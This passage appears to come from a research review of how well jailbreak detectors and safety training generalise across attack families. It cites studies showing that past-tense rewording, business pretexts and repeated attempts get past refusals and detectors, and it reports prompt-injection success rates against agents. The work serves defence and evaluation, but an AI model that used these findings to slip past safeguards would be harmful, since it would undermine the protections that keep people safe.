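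The detection rate avoids this problem because it counts only harmful prompts. Young does not give it separately for the two sets, but the overall results are enough to estimate it. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten new benign prompts.

| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection rate, public | Estimated detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
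| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
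| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |

The tenth detector, a community version of LlamaGuard, caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall.

The estimates show that some detectors caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed nearly four fifths of them in each, even though its accuracy fell by 26 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also performed about equally on both. The detection rates of the three detectors that did best on the public prompts still fell sharply. Qwen3Guard-8B went from catching about nine in ten attacks to about one in three.

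Such a fall has two possible explanations, with very different consequences. One is contamination, where a detector's developers trained it on prompts that also appear in the test. The other is a change of style, since a detector that has never seen any of the test prompts might still recognise blunt requests more easily than requests with a plausible business reason. Young's new prompts were both unpublished and different in style, so the gap does not show how much each explanation contributed. Young acknowledges that the results do not prove contamination.

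Some of the other figures suggest that style matters a good deal. Taken together, the ten detectors let through 87.3% of the new prompts with a business pretext and 73.8% of those with a research pretext. They also let through 45.9% of one set of jailbreaks collected online, but only 7.8% to 24.4% of the JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the category. Although both the online jailbreaks and the JailbreakBench prompts were public, the detectors' developers may have trained more on JailbreakBench, so this comparison does not rule out contamination.

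A cleaner experiment would vary the novelty of the requests and their style separately, by writing new requests in the old blunt style and rewriting old requests in the new professional style. Suppose a detector catches 90% of old blunt prompts and 30% of new professional ones. If it catches 88% of new blunt prompts, familiarity with the old prompts explains very little of the drop. If it catches only 35%, the 90% score came mostly from familiarity with the public prompts. More varied training data would help in the first case, while the main need in the second is a test that the developers have not seen.

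Some of the apparent misses may also be disagreements about what to block. One of Young's published examples of a new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). A company's security officer could reasonably ask this, and a detector that let it through would arguably be right. Young reports close agreement between the annotators who labelled the new prompts, but annotators can agree on a rule that is stricter than the one a detector's developers had in mind.

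The new prompts are also a small sample, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young notes that the study's choice of styles may have favoured attacks expected to succeed. The prompts show that several leading detectors miss a plausible kind of attack, but finding out whether attackers use it often would require a comparison with logs.

### What researchers collect

Combining many benchmarks might make up for the narrowness of any single one. Hong and colleagues did this with JailbreakDB, which they assembled while reviewing 272 papers on attacks and defences. It contains 445,752 prompts labelled as jailbreaks from 48 sources, and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14 sources.

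The label is broader than the usual meaning of jailbreak because it covers plain harmful requests as well as disguised ones. A separate column marks whether a tactic has been applied to the prompt, and others record the source and any system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. An auditor can use these columns to separate the two sides of the grid, at least roughly. The tactic column contains only a yes or a no, so comparing role-play with translation would require labeling the prompts again.

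JailbreakDB is best understood as a record of what researchers have published. Some of its sources contain prompts that people posted online, and others contain the output of automated attack programs, including test cases from HarmBench's first release. The size of a source is a poor measure of how common an attack is, because a program can produce thousands of variants of an attack that no criminal has used, and a successful fraudster's prompts may never become public.

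Attacks also make up a much larger share of JailbreakDB than of ordinary traffic. About 29% of its prompts are labeled as jailbreaks, whereas Lin and colleagues judged 7.1% of the messages in their ToxicChat sample toxic. JailbreakDB's benign prompts include parts of OpenHermes, a collection of synthetic instructions that may differ from what people type into a chatbot.

Hong and colleagues recommend testing a defence on jailbreaks sampled as evenly as possible across sources, and reporting the result for each source alongside a simple average. This stops the largest sources from dominating, but it also gives each of the 48 sources a weight of about 2.1%, which reflects how researchers happened to package their data. The separate results are more useful than the average because a developer with information about real traffic can reweight them.

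JailbreakDB's size and variety make it useful for finding gaps in detectors. If a detector fails on one source and succeeds on the other 47, its developers have found a specific weakness, whatever real traffic looks like. But pooling sources cannot add an attack that none of them contains, and a large collection of prompts does not guarantee a broad test. Hong and colleagues ran their own main experiments on 100 requests from three other benchmarks, and their platform supports only single-turn interactions with the target model. Young's test was also single-turn and entirely in English.

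### Tests based on production data

A company that runs a chatbot can build a test from its own traffic. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such test, Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI introduced earlier with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says the conversations are more representative of production data than its earlier tests of disallowed content, and are therefore "highly multi-turn and less straightforward".

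The choice of test affected how the models compared. On OpenAI's standard set, the two open-weight gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of the company's o4-mini. On Production Benchmarks, they tended to do significantly better than o4-mini, except in the category for violent wrongdoing, where the smaller gpt-oss model did worse than o4-mini but still better than GPT-4o.

This is evidence that a test with longer, less obvious conversations can reveal differences that a simpler one misses. It does not show which change was responsible, because the new set differs from the old one in the number of turns, in how directly users ask and probably in the mix of requests. Young's new prompts have the same problem.

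OpenAI describes the set as "more representative" but does not say whether the conversations came from users or were written to resemble theirs, or how it selected them. It also describes the set as more challenging. If it favoured difficult conversations, the set is not a random sample of traffic, and a 5% failure rate on it would not mean that 5% of comparable conversations in deployment go wrong.

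Keeping such a test private makes other developers less likely to train on it and protects users whose conversations it may contain, but it also prevents outsiders from running any of the six comparisons on it. OpenAI could make most of these comparisons possible without releasing any prompts. It could publish the share of each tactic, language and type of harm in both the test and a random sample of its traffic, along with the distribution of conversation lengths.

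<!-- Note to editor, not for print: I did not use the GPT-5 System Card (S5). The researcher was refused a copy of what they believed to be the same document, with an instruction not to seek it under another address, and asked you whether that covers this page; I saw no answer. The GPT-5 scores and OpenAI's account of its standard set as saturated are therefore missing. The pages also held no newer OpenAI or Anthropic system cards, so present practice is not covered. -->

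## What happens when attack types are added to or left out of safety data

A dataset that differs from real attacks may still be good training data if a model trained to resist its attacks also resists the ones it leaves out. Comparing two existing datasets cannot settle this, because they also differ in size, quality and the responses they teach. A controlled experiment changes only the attack families in the data. The researcher trains the same model once with a family and once without it, using the same number of examples, then tests both versions on the same prompts from families that neither has seen.

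Write *sⱼ(F)* for the success rate of attack family *j* against a defence trained on the set of families *F*. The effect of adding family *i* is

$$\Delta_{ij} = s_j(F) - s_j(F \cup \{i\})$$

A positive value means the addition helped. When *i* and *j* are the same family, the value shows whether the defence can learn that family at all. When they differ, it measures transfer. Developers would need examples of only one family if transfer were always complete, but of every family if it were always zero. A negative value between different families means that adding examples of one weakened the defence against the other. Published experiments contain examples of all three outcomes, but most also let something else vary, usually the amount of data.

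### Adding families to a steering defence

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design with a defence called AlphaSteer. This steering method adjusts the model's internal activations as it reads a prompt, pushing it towards refusing harmful ones, and leaves its parameters unchanged. The team trained AlphaSteer on a growing list of attack families, using Mistral-7B as the model, and tested each version on six families.

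GCG adds a machine-optimised string to a request. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz evolve long templates, PAIR and TAP have a language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and FewShot works from example prompts. Bold marks the attack families in the training data.

| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Average, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 | 59.7 |
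| GCG | **8.8** | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | **8.1** | **1.9** | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | **8.4** | **1.5** | **4.2** | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| All six | **8.2** | **1.8** | **3.4** | **7.8** | **7.2** | **6.8** | – |

The StrongREJECT score for each attack family fell to single digits once that family was in the training data, while the average for unseen families stayed near 30. StrongREJECT grades the answers, so a score of 35 does not mean that 35% of attempts succeeded.

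That average covers fewer families in each row, so comparing the same families is more reliable. PAIR, TAP and FewShot together averaged 56.3 with no defence. Training on GCG alone lowered their average to 32.8, which is substantial transfer from a single, very different family. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz lowered it by only another 3.3 points, to 29.6. Including PAIR, TAP and FewShot in the training data lowered it to 7.2.

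The defence therefore learned something general about harmful requests from the first family, but little from the next two beyond how to handle those attacks. Coverage would seem hardly to matter to a developer who looked only at the first step, but would seem to be all that matters if they looked only at the last.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept the number of examples fixed. If the data grew with each row, the added volume could have helped the unseen families as well as the added variety, which would make the 3.3 points even less impressive. A bigger limitation is that the last step adds three families at once. PAIR and TAP work in similar ways, so training on one might have been enough to stop both. The table also comes from one model, one defence and one order of adding families, with no repeated runs.

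### Replacing a detector's reference prompts

Some detectors store example prompts and compare each new prompt with them. MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) stores 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. At each layer of the model, it ranks them by how closely their internal representations resemble the new prompt's, and records how many malicious examples rank ahead of the nearest benign ones. A second component learns which sequences of ranks are normal for benign prompts and flags prompts with unusual sequences.

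In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) replaced 200 of the 600 malicious examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with prompts built like SAA. SAA is an attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix. The number and positions of the examples stayed the same, and none of the new prompts appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They reset the detector's threshold after each change, aiming to flag 5% of benign prompts.

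The table gives detection rates, averaged over three sets of examples.

| Model | SAA: original set | SAA: ordinary swap | SAA: suffix swap | Other eleven families: original set | Other eleven: ordinary swap | Other eleven: suffix swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
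| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100% after the suffix swap, and the ordinary swap had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the missing attack family caused the failure to detect SAA. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell from 61.0% to 56.4% after the suffix swap, but it fell just as far after the ordinary swap, so the suffix examples did not cause the drop.

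On the other three models, they did reduce detection of the other eleven families. The drop was six or seven points on Llama-3 and Vicuna compared with the control. On Mistral, detection of those families collapsed, and SAA detection also fell slightly. The SAA drop may be chance, because redrawing the reference examples on Mistral could move SAA detection anywhere from 0% to 100%. The collapse on the other families is less likely to be chance, because it recurred in two variants of the suffix swap, which left average detection of those families at 12.0% and 13.8%.

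Whether such a trade is worth making depends on the attack distribution. Suppose SAA makes up a share *w* of attacks and the other eleven families split the rest equally. On Llama-3, the suffix swap changes overall detection, in percentage points, by

$$99.8w - 6.2(1 - w)$$

compared with the ordinary swap. This is positive if SAA makes up more than about 6% of attacks. The break-even point for Vicuna is also about 6%, while on Mistral no share would justify the swap. A team that checked only the family it had just added would have missed the cost on Llama-3 and Vicuna entirely.

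### The 2024 training experiments

Steering and reference sets leave the model's parameters fixed, but two experiments from 2024 changed how the model was trained. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so the percentages are out of date. The comparisons are still useful because later work has mostly studied other kinds of defence.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording harmful requests as questions about the past, which takes almost no skill, can get past refusal training. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench this way, with up to 20 versions of each, and counted a request as a success if any version worked. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88%, or 65% under a different judge. A single attempt per request succeeded 57%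 of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 specifically to resist GCG, another family of attacks, but past-tense questions still succeeded against it for 98% of requests. R2D2 did not refuse reliably even without an attack, since 23% of direct requests succeeded, but it is a clear case of protection limited largely to attacks like those in the training data.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then added the missing family by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing everything, and tested it on the other 50 requests.

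| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success rate | Borderline benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model had never trained on the 50 test requests, so this is evidence of transfer down a column of the grid, from some harmful requests to others disguised in the same way. However, zero successes in 50 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of about 6%. The experiment also does not show transfer to other columns, because it tested the fine-tuned models only on present-tense and past-tense requests.

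Every fine-tuned model was trained on the same number of refusal examples. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from roughly 19,300 in the 2% mix to 900 in the 30% mix. Depending on the mix, the same 394 attacks could produce a model that refused 6% of borderline benign prompts or one that refused 61%, so an experiment that adds attacks also has to report how often the model refuses harmless prompts.

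In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues ran a broader version of the test with WildJailbreak, a dataset they built from tactics found in real chat logs. The dataset combines plain harmful requests, plain benign requests, jailbreaks, and benign prompts written to look like jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on general instructions plus different combinations of these four types.

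| Safety data added | Success: plain requests (HarmBench) | Success: DAN jailbreaks | Success: WildJailbreak's own test | Benign lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and benign | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreaks and benign lookalikes | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
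| Plain harmful and jailbreaks | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests nearly solved the plain-request test but helped much less on the jailbreak tests. A model trained on jailbreaks and their benign lookalikes still gave harmful help on 20.8% of plain requests, which might seem the easier case. A developer who collects only sophisticated attacks can therefore leave the model weak against the plain requests that dominate public chat logs.

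Adding the benign lookalikes also lowered the success rate of the DAN jailbreaks, from 44.3% to 16.0%. This is surprising, since those examples teach the model to answer. Plausibly, a model that sees jailbreaks only with refusals can learn to refuse anything written in that style, while a model that also sees the style on harmless prompts has to learn what makes a request harmful. The drop could instead come from training on more safety data. WildJailbreak has only about 50,000 plain harmful requests, and the full mix used 200,000 examples, so at least some of the smaller mixes must have contained less safety data.

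WildJailbreak's own test used the same generator and tactics as its training data, so the 1.7% success rate applies to familiar attacks. The DAN prompts are a better test of unseen attacks because they came from elsewhere. However, they were not entirely new, since WildChat, one of the logs that supplied the tactics, contains thousands of pasted DAN templates.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on a mix of older, publicly available safety datasets that included DAN prompts. The success rate of DAN attacks fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the rate on WildJailbreak's test fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%. The mix contained two other datasets, so the DAN prompts may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the improvement was mostly limited to DAN attacks, which is consistent with the past-tense results.

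### More varied training data

Developers now train on far more kinds of failure than these experiments included, and enough variety might eventually produce general resistance. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on detectors. Commercial detectors have already been trained on most known failures, so the team trained its own from Gemma 2 9B on data that deliberately left out seven kinds: jailbreaks, two forms of deception about tool use, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user.

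With a threshold that flagged 1% of safe conversations, the detector caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations similar to its training data, but only 46.3% of the jailbreaks. Its average detection rate across the seven kinds was 38.8%.

Feng and colleagues then added the missing kinds of attack back. Adding several kinds together may improve detection of another only because one of them closely resembles it. To separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance, they trained one detector on each kind, on top of the original data. For each kind tested, they counted the conversations flagged by at least one of the six detectors trained on the other kinds, and compared this with the number flagged by a single detector trained on all six together. If variety has a benefit of its own, the single detector should do better.

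It did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, and about the same on most of the others. The team concludes that variety helps with some failures but is not dependable. This comparison may be slightly too harsh on variety, because the single detector matched the six under a stricter limit. It could flag only 1% of safe conversations, while six detectors that each flag 1% could together flag up to 6%.

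The study also provides limited evidence about jailbreaks, because only one of its seven tests covered them and the team did not vary the jailbreak families within that test. It is better evidence about very distant transfer, such as from flattery to insecure code, than about transfer between jailbreak families, such as from role-play to translation.

Feng and colleagues also tried to catch failures that the data did not cover by flagging unfamiliar conversations. They combined the detector with two measures of how unusual a conversation was, one based on the model's internal activations and the other on how predictable the text was. This raised jailbreak detection from 46.3% to 70.0%, but the combined system also flagged 97.8% of a set of harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from its safe training examples.

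### Defences that need few jailbreak examples

Some recent defences have transferred far better than AlphaSteer did. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's parameters fixed and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The largest training set had 60 benign prompts and 60 harmful ones, divided equally between plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG. The test set had 2,115 harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of which were not in the training data.

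The table shows the share of attacks rejected by different defences trained on the same 120 examples.

| Defence | Llama-3.1 | DeepSeek | OpenChat-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 61.7% | 43.2% |
| AttentionSwitch | 99.4% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| DDPO | 96.5% | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| ASGuard | 90.9% | 62.7% | 97.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 83.4% | 99.5% | 60.6% |

On OpenChat, AttentionSwitch failed to reject about 56 of the 2,115 prompts. If the nine kinds of attack were equally common in the test, 1,410 of the prompts were of unseen kinds. Even if all 56 failures were among them, the defence rejected 96% of the unseen attacks. It answered 97.0% of ordinary benign prompts, compared with 99.4% for the undefended model.

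Every defence in the table used the same data, so the differences come from what each method learned from it. ASGuard, which also rescales attention heads, barely changed DeepSeek's results. On OpenChat it rejected nearly all the attacks but answered only 70.8% of benign prompts. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, left OpenChat answering only 3.0% of benign prompts. The experimenters designed AttentionSwitch and may have tuned it more carefully than the other defences, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such large differences. How much a gap in a dataset matters can therefore depend on the defence.

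The published comparison used the same three attack families throughout, so it does not show what any one family contributed. It also does not show how different the unseen attacks were from those three. GCG, for example, is one of several methods that use a model's gradients to search for effective strings, so a test attack counted as unseen could still closely resemble it.

Chen and colleagues went further and trained a defence without any jailbreak prompts. They started with the model's activations on plain harmful requests that it refused. To simulate the effects of jailbreaks, they searched for directions in which shifting those activations changed the model's behaviour, favouring shifts that were hard for the current defence to correct. They then trained the defence to steer the shifted activations back towards refusal, and repeated the search and training.

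On Mistral, the defence brought the average score for the six families down to 5.3, slightly better than the 5.9 that AlphaSteer reached after training on all six. The scores were also slightly better on Llama-3 and almost equal on Qwen-2.5. Training on examples of each family was therefore enough to protect against these attacks, but it wasn't necessary. The defence raised the share of borderline benign prompts that Mistral refused from 1.7% to 20.7%, though AlphaSteer's 25.6% was worse. Chen and colleagues warn that simulated shifts may not reach the states produced by ciphers and other encodings.

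On a narrower problem, a detector caught nearly all attacks of types left out of its training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard on attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, trained the detector on the other three and tested it on the missing one. Average detection was 99.98%, with no false alarms. All four families ask for the same thing, so a detector that recognises that request has less need to recognise how each family disguises it. Benign prompts that were easy to tell apart from attacks could also produce such high scores. In either case, the result is no reason to expect similar performance on general jailbreaks, which can ask for anything from malware to a forged letter.

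### Why protection transfers or stays put

Some defences learn the surface features of the attacks in their data. In the clearest case, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks without benign lookalikes. The model refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in the same style, but gave harmful help on 44.3% of DAN attacks, which were written in a different style. It had apparently learned the style of the WildJailbreak prompts more than what made them harmful.

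Tehabsim and colleagues traced part of MTK's behaviour on Llama-2 to three formatting errors in PKU-SafeRLHF. Across 50 draws of the reference set, the detector ranked SAA prompts above benign ones more reliably when the set contained more of these errors (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing the errors with ordinary malicious prompts made the ranking worse. The errors had little to do with harm, but they happened to resemble the attack. They affected the ranking more than the detection rate at the 5% threshold, so they do not explain the large gains from the suffix swap.

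The unfamiliar suffix could also hide a request the detector would otherwise have caught. The team applied SAA to 850 different harmful requests and then removed the suffix. Detection rose from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3 but only from 1.8% to 6.7% on Vicuna, so something other than the suffix must also have prevented detection there.

Shared components explain the successes better. Every jailbreak contains a harmful request, and a defence that detects the request despite its disguise gets some protection against new disguises. This would account for the large drop on PAIR, TAP and FewShot when AlphaSteer was trained only on GCG. Tehabsim and colleagues found similar partial transfer with a simple probe trained on the same 1,600 examples as MTK. The malicious examples came from collections of harmful requests such as AdvBench, yet the probe caught an average of 40% to 71% of attacks across twelve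 jailbreak families, depending on the model. On three of the four models, it caught almost none of the SAA prompts.

Different attacks may also have similar effects inside the model. Chen and colleagues build on earlier work which found that suppressing a single direction in a model's activations can stop it from refusing. If many jailbreaks work by moving the model away from refusal, a defence that corrects this movement can cover attacks whose wording has nothing in common. During training, the team measured how much its simulated activations overlapped with those from real attacks, and the defence improved as the overlap grew. However, both would tend to change as training went on, and the team does not treat the link as proof that one caused the other.

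Andriushchenko and Flammarion use the same idea to explain why refusals can fail when a request changes tense. Earlier studies had found that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. The pair suggest that models represent the same request similarly across languages but differently across tenses, even though a change of tense looks much smaller to a person than a translation. They did not measure the representations. If they are right, whether refusals carry over from one request to another depends more on how similarly the model represents the two than on how similar they look to a person.

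A third possibility is that a defence has too little capacity, so learning one family makes it worse at another. AlphaSteer showed no sign of this. Its score on GCG stayed between 8.1 and 8.8 as the team added the other five families, and the version trained on all six handled each one. Its failures on unseen families therefore came from missing examples, not limited capacity. In a separate comparison on Mistral, replacing the linear correction with a small neural network improved scores by less than 1.5 points on each of five families.

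MTK seems to have a problem of this kind. Its examples all feed into one ranking, and one threshold applies to every family. New examples can change the scores of both benign prompts and other attacks. After the threshold moves to keep false alarms at 5%, an attack that used to score just above it may fall below. More examples would not necessarily help, because the interference comes from how the detector combines them.

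Larger models help, but they don't remove the need to deal with kinds of failure missing from the data. Feng and colleagues found that detection of these failures improved as model size increased from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. But the smallest model, combined with a measure of unfamiliarity, did at least as well as the largest one without it.

Protection transfers most reliably between harmful requests that use the same disguise. Transfer between attack families is common but partial, and it varies with the defence at least as much as with the data. Transfer is least reliable when a new disguise changes how the model represents the request, and a developer cannot identify those disguises just by reading them.

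### Covering skills instead of whole attacks

If training against one attack also protects against others that share its components, developers could try to cover those components directly. According to the skill-coverage hypothesis, most new jailbreaks recombine reusable skills (roughly the same as tactics), such as inventing a pretext or splitting up a task. A defence that had learned these skills would then recognise a new attack as a new combination of them.

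This approach is attractive because there are far fewer skills than attacks. Jiang and colleagues began with 35 tactics they had identified by hand and built each jailbreak from two to seven of them. That allows about 8.7 million combinations, even before varying the harmful request. No dataset could contain them all, but a modest one could show each tactic many times in different combinations.

WildJailbreak's test is consistent with the hypothesis. Its attacks apply sampled tactics to harmful requests. Training on other attacks made this way cut their success rate from 71.0% to 1.7%, while training on plain requests alone cut it only to about 58%. But the same language models wrote the training and test prompts, so the trained model could have learned their writing style as well as the tactics. A cleaner test would train on some pairs of tactics, such as role-play with translation and flattery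 with a false pretext, then test on a new pair, role-play with flattery, using prompts written by people who had not seen the training data. A separate test on a tactic missing from training would show how much the protection depends on having seen each tactic.

The hypothesis also requires the number of skills to be reasonably small, and the chat logs offer less support for this. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 identify the tactics in each prompt and then clustered similar ones. They counted 2,526 clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 3,903 in WildChat and 5,688 in the two combined. If the clustering was consistent, only 741 appeared in both logs, or 29% of the clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 19% of those in WildChat. The shared tactics probably account for far more than 29% of actual use, and the automatic clustering may have split some tactics into several. Even so, a collection of tactics from one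 service could miss many that users try on another.

Attacks with many parts make incomplete coverage of skills more costly. The user-written prompts in the two logs contained an average of 6.3 tactics each. Suppose a dataset covers 90% of tactics by frequency of use, and an attacker picks six independently. The chance that the dataset covers all six is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

so only about half of the attacks would consist entirely of familiar parts. The chance that at least one of the six is familiar is above 99.9%. Which figure matters depends on the defence. A detector that flags any known tactic needs to recognise only one, but it would also flag harmless role-play and translation. A defence that has to see through every layer to find the request needs them all.

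The past-tense result shows that leaving a single tactic out of safety data can matter. Rewording a request in the past tense is simple and needs no role-play, pretext or code, yet the models' other safety training gave little protection against it. About 400 examples were enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse these requests, but they could be written only after someone had found the tactic.

<!-- Note to editor, not for print: "Adversarial Déjà Vu" (2025) was not among the pages, so the skill-coverage hypothesis appears here without that paper's results. The researcher's note on AttentionSwitch also mentions an appendix ablation (96.44% attack rejection from plain harmful requests alone, 96.58% with three families). The page text I had did not include it, so I left it out. It would count against the importance of coverage and is worth checking and adding. -->

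## What a fixed test set can say about attackers who adapt

Attackers could get past refusal training by changing the tense of a request, which took only a willingness to try something else after a refusal. Most attack datasets don't account for this persistence. They contain finished prompts, and a tester sends each one and counts the successes. Someone who wants a particular answer can repeat a failed prompt, reword it or switch tactics. A low average success rate therefore sets no upper bound on a persistent attacker's success, even if the dataset matches real traffic exactly.

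### Repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent of each other. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 200, that is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that 0.5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average success rate is the same, but an attacker who wants help with one particular request still has only a 0.5% chance of getting it after 200 tries. An attacker who doesn't care which request works, and picks a new one at random each time, still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

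The table shows the chance of success for an attacker who picks one request at random and keeps trying it.

| How the 0.5% average arises | 1 try | 20 tries | 200 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| One request in ten succeeds 5% of the time, the rest never | 0.5% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| One request in 200 always succeeds, the rest never | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

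A tester who sends each request once gets 0.5% in every row and cannot tell them apart. In the first row, a provider that cuts off an account after 20 tries instead of 200 lowers the attacker's chance of success from 63% to under 10%, provided the attacker can't open new accounts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in results for 159 HarmBench requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over all requests usually fell much more slowly, because some requests had very low success rates.

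Attacks on AI agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf, show the same pattern. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still made it perform 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours they targeted.

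If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have elicited about 30 of the 37 behaviours at least once. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain behaviours. Participants chose their own targets, so some of this concentration may reflect where they put their effort. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

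### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can rarely make thousands of tries per request, but they can estimate the result from fewer. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 tries at each of 159 HarmBench requests and predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries. They fitted a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the spread of success rates across requests, and their predictions missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Putting each request's observed success rate directly into the formula above gave an average error of 12.04 points, because that method gives a request that failed all 100 times no chance of succeeding later.

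More tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters and capitals in a request worked less often on the first try than adding suffixes from a trained attack model. By the fifteenth try, the random changes had succeeded on more requests than the suffixes. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

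A different problem is predicting the worst prompt among many that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that fails in every test may still have a small chance of working. Their method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and uses only the ten highest scores in the sample. The highest score to expect among *n* prompts then rises roughly in a straight line:

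$$\text{highest score} \approx c + d \log n$$

The tester estimates *c* and *d* from the small sample and extends the line to a larger *n*.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the results with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

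Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. In that test, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

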